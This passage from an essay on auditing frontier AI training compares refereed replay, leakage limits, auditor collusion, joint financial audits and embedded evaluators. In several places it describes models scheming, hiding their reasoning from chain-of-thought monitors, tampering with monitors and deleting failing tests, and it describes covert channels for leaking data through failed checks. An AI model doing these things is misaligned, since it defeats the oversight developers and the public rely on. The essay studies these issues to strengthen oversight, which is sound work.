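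The referee then runs a second search within the disputed step, which is a sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. The parties submit hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If they disagree about an input, the referee makes them prove where it came from in the state they had both accepted. If they agree on the inputs but disagree about the output, the referee performs that one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

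One honest auditor is enough for this to work. Even if four others side with a lying developer, the referee will find the operation they got wrong, whereas the honest auditor would lose a majority vote. If every party lies, the referee accepts a false result.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, some of them demanding:

- *An honest auditor has replayed the false part.* Auditors who only sample the run will usually dispute a short stretch. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 steps between two checkpoints, but there is no dispute at all if no honest auditor picked that stretch.
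- *Honest replays match exactly.* Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of additions on different GPUs. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer with it on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on the older T4. It works only when each party uses a single GPU, and they left larger systems to future work.
- *The referee is neutral and well informed.* It has to know the model's structure, initial weights and training data. In a frontier audit, an enclave or a sealed room would have to play this part.
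- *The parties answer.* The rules need deadlines, with defeat for anyone who misses one, or a losing party could stall indefinitely.

An outsider cannot verify the result alone, as Xia and colleagues point out, whereas anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, do not require the computation to be repeated exactly. They measured how much each operation's result varies between four types of GPU, and their protocol searches for the first part of the computation where the difference exceeds that range. Once the search has narrowed to one operation, the protocol can test it against a mathematical limit on rounding error, without a vote. If that test is inconclusive, a small committee repeats the operation and votes on whether the result is within the measured range.

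The committee's standard is much stricter, because in language models the measured ranges were 100 to 1,000 times narrower than the mathematical limits. Attacks designed to stay within the mathematical limits succeeded up to 2.4% of the time on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and none succeeded against the measured ranges. But the committee needs an honest majority, so tolerating small differences gives up the main advantage of refereed replay. Exact repetition may be worth a considerable slowdown for that reason alone. Yao and colleagues also designed the protocol mainly for models whose weights are public, and they assume a challenger has about as much computing power as the party it challenges.

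Either kind of referee can settle only disputes about what the declared program should have computed. Auditors still need a voting rule for questions of judgement, such as whether a reward encourages deception or whether a test score is dangerously high.

### What verdicts leak

At one bit each, 10,000 yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,250 bytes. That is far too little to steal a frontier model's weights, but it is about 200 words of English, enough to describe a learning-rate schedule or the proportions of a training dataset. For example, an auditor could learn the shares of 20 data sources, each to the nearest percent, by asking 140 well-chosen questions.

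The greatest risk comes from auditors who can choose their own thresholds. An auditor can ask whether the run used more than a certain number of tokens, then adjust the number after each answer to narrow down the true figure. The parties should therefore fix the thresholds before the run.

The voting rule also affects how much information can leak. If five auditors publish separate verdicts on 10,000 checks, they can release up to 6,250 bytes. Publishing only the group's decision keeps the limit at 1,250 bytes, but it also hides an auditor who never objects. The group could publish the combined verdict and seal the signed individual votes for use in a later inquiry.

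Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer monitor the content of the information that leaves as well as the amount. A developer that knows which tests will run can predict most of the results and look for unexpected ones. Suppose it expects 10,000 passes and will inspect the checking program if more than ten checks fail. A corrupt program could then send a message only through its choice of which checks to fail, and ten failures can carry about 111 bits, or 14 bytes, which could still reveal a few settings.

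Disputes can reveal much more about the model than verdicts do. To recompute one operation, the referee may need dozens of megabytes of the model's internal numbers, over 10,000 times as much data as all the yes-or-no verdicts combined. An auditor could therefore raise false disputes to see more of the model, unless the referee works in a protected environment and releases only the loser's name.

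### Non-collusion in practice

Designers of cryptographic protocols can assume that certain parties do not collude, but whether auditors collude depends on who pays them, where their staff used to work and whether they need the developer to give them access again.

Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. An auditor known for harsh verdicts may not get the next contract. If all five auditors soften their findings to stay on good terms with the developer, the effect is the same as if they had agreed to do so.

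Auditors may also be linked in less obvious ways, such as depending on the same philanthropic funder, recruiting from the same developer or renting machines in the same data centre. Arun and colleagues give a shared data centre as an example of how supposedly separate parties can suffer related faults. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient one. They also call for cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors, and for an official body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that depend less on the companies being audited.

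Who chooses the auditors matters as much as who pays them. Suppose four of 20 qualified auditors are too lenient. A developer that picks its own panel of five can hire all four and control a majority. If someone else draws the panel at random, the chance that it includes at least three of them is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{16}{2} + \binom{4}{4}\binom{16}{1}}{\binom{20}{5}} = \frac{496}{15{,}504} \approx 3.2\%$$

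It may take years before there are 20 auditors capable of checking a frontier run. Brundage and colleagues suggest forming consortia to combine scarce expertise, but firms that partner on one audit may be reluctant to contradict each other in the next.

### Evidence from joint financial audits

Accounting has decades of experience with requiring a second auditor. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) defines a joint audit as one in which two or more independent auditors plan together, share the work, review each other's part and sign a single report for which they are jointly liable. The paper distinguishes this from doing all the work twice and from having each auditor give a separate opinion on separate records.

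France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. Denmark required them from 1930 until it made them voluntary in 2005. In both countries, the second auditor was sometimes only nominally independent. A French report in 1993 found that at 20% of the 100 largest companies, the two auditors belonged to the same network, and the profession then banned the practice.

Denmark had no rule on how joint auditors should split the work. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, the French audit regulator H3C's summary of a comparative study, describes the "lunch auditor", who attended a few meetings, read the plan and the summary, and signed. According to H3C's *Joint Audit in France* (2022), one firm received more than 80% of the fees in over half of the Danish audits that researchers surveyed. In the first year after Denmark stopped requiring joint audits, 68% of listed companies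 chose a single auditor, and by 2019, 98% had one.

French rules are stricter. The regulator, H3C, presumes that a split of hours and fees within 60–40 is balanced and that one beyond 70–30 is not. Each auditor must review the other's work, and if they disagree, the published report must show both opinions. H3C says that having two auditors helped uncover problems at Vivendi Universal and Marionnaud, although it was defending its own system.

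#### Quality

Researchers cannot directly observe how good an audit was, so many use abnormal accruals as a proxy. These are the part of a company's reported profit that reflects accounting estimates rather than cash and that its normal business does not explain. Large values may indicate that managers have manipulated the accounts.

Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that studies of Denmark before and after 2005 found no effect on this measure. In a survey reported in *From joint to single audits*, most Danish finance chiefs also thought that one large firm did as good a job as two auditors. These studies compare similar companies under two rules, which is a strength. But Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues (2021) object in *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* that other European audit reforms came into force in the same period. And since one firm did most of the work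 in many Danish audits, the results are weak evidence about audits in which two firms really share it.

Garcia-Blandon and colleagues compared large French companies with those in 15 other European countries from 2009 to 2016 and found no difference in abnormal accruals. French companies were, if anything, more likely to report profits just above a benchmark, which can be another sign of manipulation. Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026), in *Mandated joint audits*, studied a large European sample and reached the opposite conclusion. They measured quality partly by auditors' willingness to warn that a company might not survive. They found that joint audits reduced audit risk and that the higher French fees reflected extra effort.

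Comparisons between countries cannot easily separate the effect of joint audits from that of France's other distinctive features, such as its fixed six-year terms for auditors. In Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary, one study found fewer abnormal accruals and better credit ratings among companies that chose them, but well-run companies may be more likely to make that choice. The evidence therefore neither establishes nor rules out that a second auditor improves quality.

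#### Cost

The evidence on cost is somewhat clearer. H3C cites estimates that joint audits cost 10% to 30% more. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, from the International Federation of Accountants, compared large listed companies in 2017 and found that, except among the very largest, fees were 10% to 28% higher in France than in the United Kingdom. Danish joint audits also had higher fees, although companies that switched to one auditor got a discount only in the first year. Studies of voluntary joint audits in the Nordic countries have had conflicting results on whether they cost more or less.

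#### Free-riding

An auditor has a reason to leave work to its partner if it pays for all of its own checking but bears only part of the loss from a missed error. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014) modelled this in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* In their model, two big firms together produce evidence exactly as precise as one big firm alone. A big firm paired with a small one produces less precise evidence, partly because the small firm has less to lose from a lawsuit or a scandal.

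The same problem could cancel the gain from the any-one rule. Two auditors who would each catch 70% of violations alone should catch 91% together. But if each relies on the other and its own rate drops to 45%, together they catch $1 - 0.55^2$, or just under 70%.

The evidence is contradictory on whether balancing the workload is a remedy. *Joint Audits* (2018) found that a more even split in France was associated with lower quality and higher fees. *Joint audit work allocation in the mandatory joint audit setting* (2026), a study of 347 companies in France and Morocco, found that an uneven split was associated with higher fees in both countries, but with lower quality and longer delays only in Morocco.

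### How far the accounting evidence carries over

Free-riding seems likely to carry over, because it depends on incentives that AI auditors would share. An auditor assigned to replay a stretch of training could skip the computation and report a match. Replay allows a countermeasure that accounting lacks. The developer could commit to the hashes of some intermediate states without revealing them, and each auditor would have to submit its own hashes before seeing anyone else's. An auditor that had skipped the work would have no hashes to submit. The group could also plant known errors in practice records to measure how often each auditor catches them and whether the auditors all miss the same ones. Without such tests, the 70% and 5% used above are guesses.

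The French and Danish cost figures are a poor guide to the cost of replay, because joint auditors mostly divide the work, whereas replaying a stretch of training twice doubles the computation. The disappointing results on audit quality may also understate how well replay would work, since a referee can prove an auditor wrong. Those results are more relevant to reading reward code or interpreting safety tests, which take as much judgement as auditing a company's accounts.

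The French safeguards conflict with the aim of dividing access among auditors. Each French auditor must understand the whole company and review the evidence its partner collected, so that it can notice faults in the other's work. Under that rule, every auditor of a frontier training run would have to see nearly everything, which would give the developer several possible sources of leaks instead of one. If the auditors review only each other's verdicts and fingerprints, the developer's secrets are safer, but a second auditor may do little real checking.

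## Divided checking compared with an embedded team

The main alternative to dividing the checks is to let one outside team see nearly everything. In September 2026, several frontier developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access.

### What the companies promised and what followed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the company's commitment. On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

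Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance.

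OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will examine training, evaluations and internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
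- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce published its conditions in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo described its team in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The arrangements differ considerably:

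| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture and similar categories | Redaction of confidential information, including evidence; no use of employees' statements unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms them | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
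| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How the limits affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions |

OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee outside an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. On 4 December, EconoTimes'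 *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the promise, although most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic itself.

### The case for seeing everything together

Apollo Research has made a detailed case for giving outside evaluators broad access, and it hopes to do this work itself. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, such as interfering with the training of its successor. It also argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose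 much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company practice, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

Apollo Research is most concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can pass tests of the final checkpoint only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict its behavior in other situations. Earlier in training, the model may be clumsier or easier to read, so scheming could be visible at an intermediate checkpoint and then become hidden as training continues. Apollo thinks this is likely but says it is very uncertain. It also admits that nobody knows how to test properly for scheming, because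 no clear case had emerged outside experiments by July 2026.

According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence. "Subversion" here means undermining the methods that keep the model or its successors aligned and under control.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and adversarial tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
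3. The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
4. The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

A training change that seems to support one claim can undermine another. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning in a model's chains of thought and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning. Test results improve and the internal monitors raise fewer alarms, which seems to support claims 2 and 3. But the model may only have learned to leave the alarming reasoning out of what it writes, which would make claim 4 false. Apollo warns that after enough rounds of this, the effect is hard to distinguish from that of training against the chain of thought directly.

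To spot the problem, an evaluator has to know why the developer added the examples. Replay would only confirm that training used them. Four auditors, each checking one claim, might all report a pass, as with the model that deleted failing tests. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor judges the whole from a part examined in isolation.

An embedded team can also pursue questions that nobody specified in advance. NPR mentions a recent outside report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development, which has raised concern about AI systems building their successors. Auditors could not have determined the extent of that use by replaying training steps.

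### The case for dividing the checks

The first worry about an embedded team is leaks. Limiting how much data leaves the developer's machines protects bulk secrets, such as training data. For short ones, such as a model's architecture, Apollo says the standard protection is a confidentiality agreement. Hackers also target evaluators. METR reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed METR's systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

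This argument is weaker than it appears, because if 600 employees already have similar access, six evaluators on company laptops add only 1% to the number of people who could leak. A better reason for concern is that METR is due to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one organisation will have sensitive information about two direct competitors.

Capture and dependence are more serious problems. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they get more access. Transluce accepts no payment, and METR has raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so neither seems to need OpenAI's money for this work. But both need OpenAI's permission, and an evaluator that loses access can't continue the investigation.

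Dividing the checks would not remove this dependence entirely, since the developer must still agree to record the run. But if the developer has published commitments and someone else holds encrypted copies of the files, auditors can finish their checks even after relations with the developer break down.

The case for dividing the checks is strongest between rival states. The United States is unlikely to let Chinese government inspectors work inside OpenAI with an employee's access, and China is equally unlikely to accept American inspectors at its own developers. Confidential checks may therefore be the only realistic kind for an agreement between them.

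OpenAI's pilot already divides some of the work by subject, but it lacks the technical protections that could make division worthwhile. Its evaluators see confidential material directly, so secrecy depends on contracts and on security at OpenAI's offices. Most of the evaluators also see too little to connect training, behaviour and company practice.

### Conditions, levels of assurance and the White House Accord

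More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It sets out five conditions:

- *Independence.* Evaluators control their own reports, do no other significant business with the developer, and take no payment that depends on their findings.
- *Several viewpoints.* Each developer embeds several organisations and encourages them to publish their disagreements with each other and with its employees.
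- *Transparency.* Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
- *Protection from retaliation.* This covers lawsuits and loss of funding.
- *Access.* Evaluators see what highly privileged employees see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The second condition guards against capture because several teams with broad, overlapping access can contradict each other. However, more people then know the secrets, and it is unclear from the record of joint financial audits how much a second auditor improves quality. OpenAI meets the request for several organisations but gives them much less access than requested. Accenture may struggle to meet the independence condition, because its ordinary business includes helping companies deploy AI.

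Even full access does not guarantee reliable findings, a concern raised in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with a company laptop still reads logs that the company's systems produced. If the developer omits a training run from those systems, the evaluator may see nothing wrong.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that can be used to compare the two approaches. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The second requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the company. METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears to be a step towards that level. Embedding alone is unlikely to reach the highest level, at which auditors can rule out significant deception, because the developer still controls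 the systems the auditors use. Brundage and colleagues want developers to pilot methods for the top two levels, and verifiable records are an obvious candidate.

Companies have publicly committed to much less. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. One external auditor is enough, and none of the four layers calls for confidential verification. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that laws might eventually follow.

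### A combined design

An embedded team is better at finding out what questions to ask, and divided checks are better at answering fixed questions without relying on one team's word. A developer could use both:

| Claim | Divided, automated check | Embedded team's part | What is possible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run stayed within its declared compute | Replay random steps from a committed record | Find out whether abandoned runs and side experiments count | Small runs; frontier scale needs research |
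| The training data contained no banned material | Search the recorded batches | Look for forms that the search would miss | The search; proof that a frontier run used those batches needs research |
| A named checkpoint achieved a safety score | Run secret questions in an enclave | Choose checkpoints and look for signs that the model recognised the test | Yes, on one server or rack |
| Users receive the model that passed | Tie answers to the model's fingerprint | Ask which other versions are in use | Yes, on protected servers |
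| Training did not encourage subversion | Count suspicious patterns in all training transcripts | Read reward code, samples and the reasons for changes | Yes, for the transcripts the developer provides |
| The model attempted no subversion inside the company | Check that nobody altered the logs | Read logs, interview staff and test the monitors | Investigation; proof that the logs are complete needs research |
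| The developer would notice subversive reasoning | Repeat fixed tests on many checkpoints | Check whether training changed how the model writes its reasoning | Partly; the science is immature |
| No undeclared training took place | Monitor network traffic and account for chips | Ask what unexplained chips are doing | Interviews; reliable detection needs research |

#### Who holds the keys

The developer would encrypt copies of selected checkpoints, batches and transcripts, and an independent data centre operator would store them. Three auditors would each hold a share of the decryption key, and any two could release the key to an enclave running an approved program. Two corrupt auditors could rebuild the key, but they would need the operator's help to get the files. Whoever writes the secret test questions would keep a separate key for those questions.

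The developer and the auditors would approve a list of programs before training begins, with limits on what each program can reveal and how often it can run. Two auditors could then start any program on the list without the developer's approval. Adding a program would require the developer and two auditors to agree, and the auditors could publish any refusal, as Transluce plans to do with refused requests for access.

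The embedded team would hold no share of the key. It could propose programs and read the examples they flag, but it could not open the encrypted files or decide whether a fixed check had passed. A developer that captured the team would therefore not control the results of the fixed checks.

#### How the two parts help each other

Suppose a run produces ten million transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks, and the model tampers with its monitor in one of every 100,000. The embedded team would have to read about 300,000 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing a case. If an automated grader caught all 100 real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other transcripts, it would flag about 10,100 in total, and the team would need to read only about 300 of those for the same chance.

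Apollo has proposed a similar arrangement in which the evaluator writes grading prompts and the developer runs them on its training data and reports the scores. The developer could leave out transcripts or change the scores, so the combined design would run the grader in an enclave and match the transcripts to fingerprints recorded during training. Apollo also expects that evaluators will need to see some raw data to write good prompts. The embedded team can read that data on the developer's premises, so not every auditor has to see it.

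#### Where to start

During the next run, developers could begin by publishing hashes of checkpoints, batches, reward code and a log of important training decisions. This takes little computation, and if developers keep the files, auditors could check them later with better methods. The parties could also rehearse on an older run, where a leak would do less damage, or on the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. Apollo suggests both options for early pilots.

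Safety tests in an enclave could start at the same time. They could build on the GPT-2 trial, but would preferably use sealed machines at a neutral site. It will take longer to replay a frontier training run, attest a whole cluster and show that no chips did secret work. Until those checks are possible, auditors should publish which claims are supported by technical evidence and which depend on trusting the developer.

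#### Signs of failure

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Outsiders could look for these signs that the embedded team is failing:

- A victim or journalist discovers a serious incident before the team does.
- The developer refuses more requests, especially about one model or department.
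- Redactions remove the evidence for the team's main conclusions.
- The developer ends the arrangement after a critical report, or hires the people who wrote favourable ones.
- The team reports a serious problem and the developer releases the model without responding to it.

The divided checks have different symptoms:

- Auditors miss errors that the group planted, or all miss the same ones.
- More replays fail to match, and the parties respond by allowing larger differences.
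- The recorded work accounts for a falling share of the data centre's capacity, and repairs do not explain the drop.
- The same two auditors approve every use of the key while the third takes no part.
- The list of programs stays the same although the embedded team keeps finding new kinds of fault.

Disagreements between the embedded team and the fixed checks are also informative. If the team finds a violation in a run that passed every fixed check, the auditors should ask whether a new program could catch it next time. If a run fails a fixed check in an area where the team saw nothing wrong, the team should find out what the developer did not show it.
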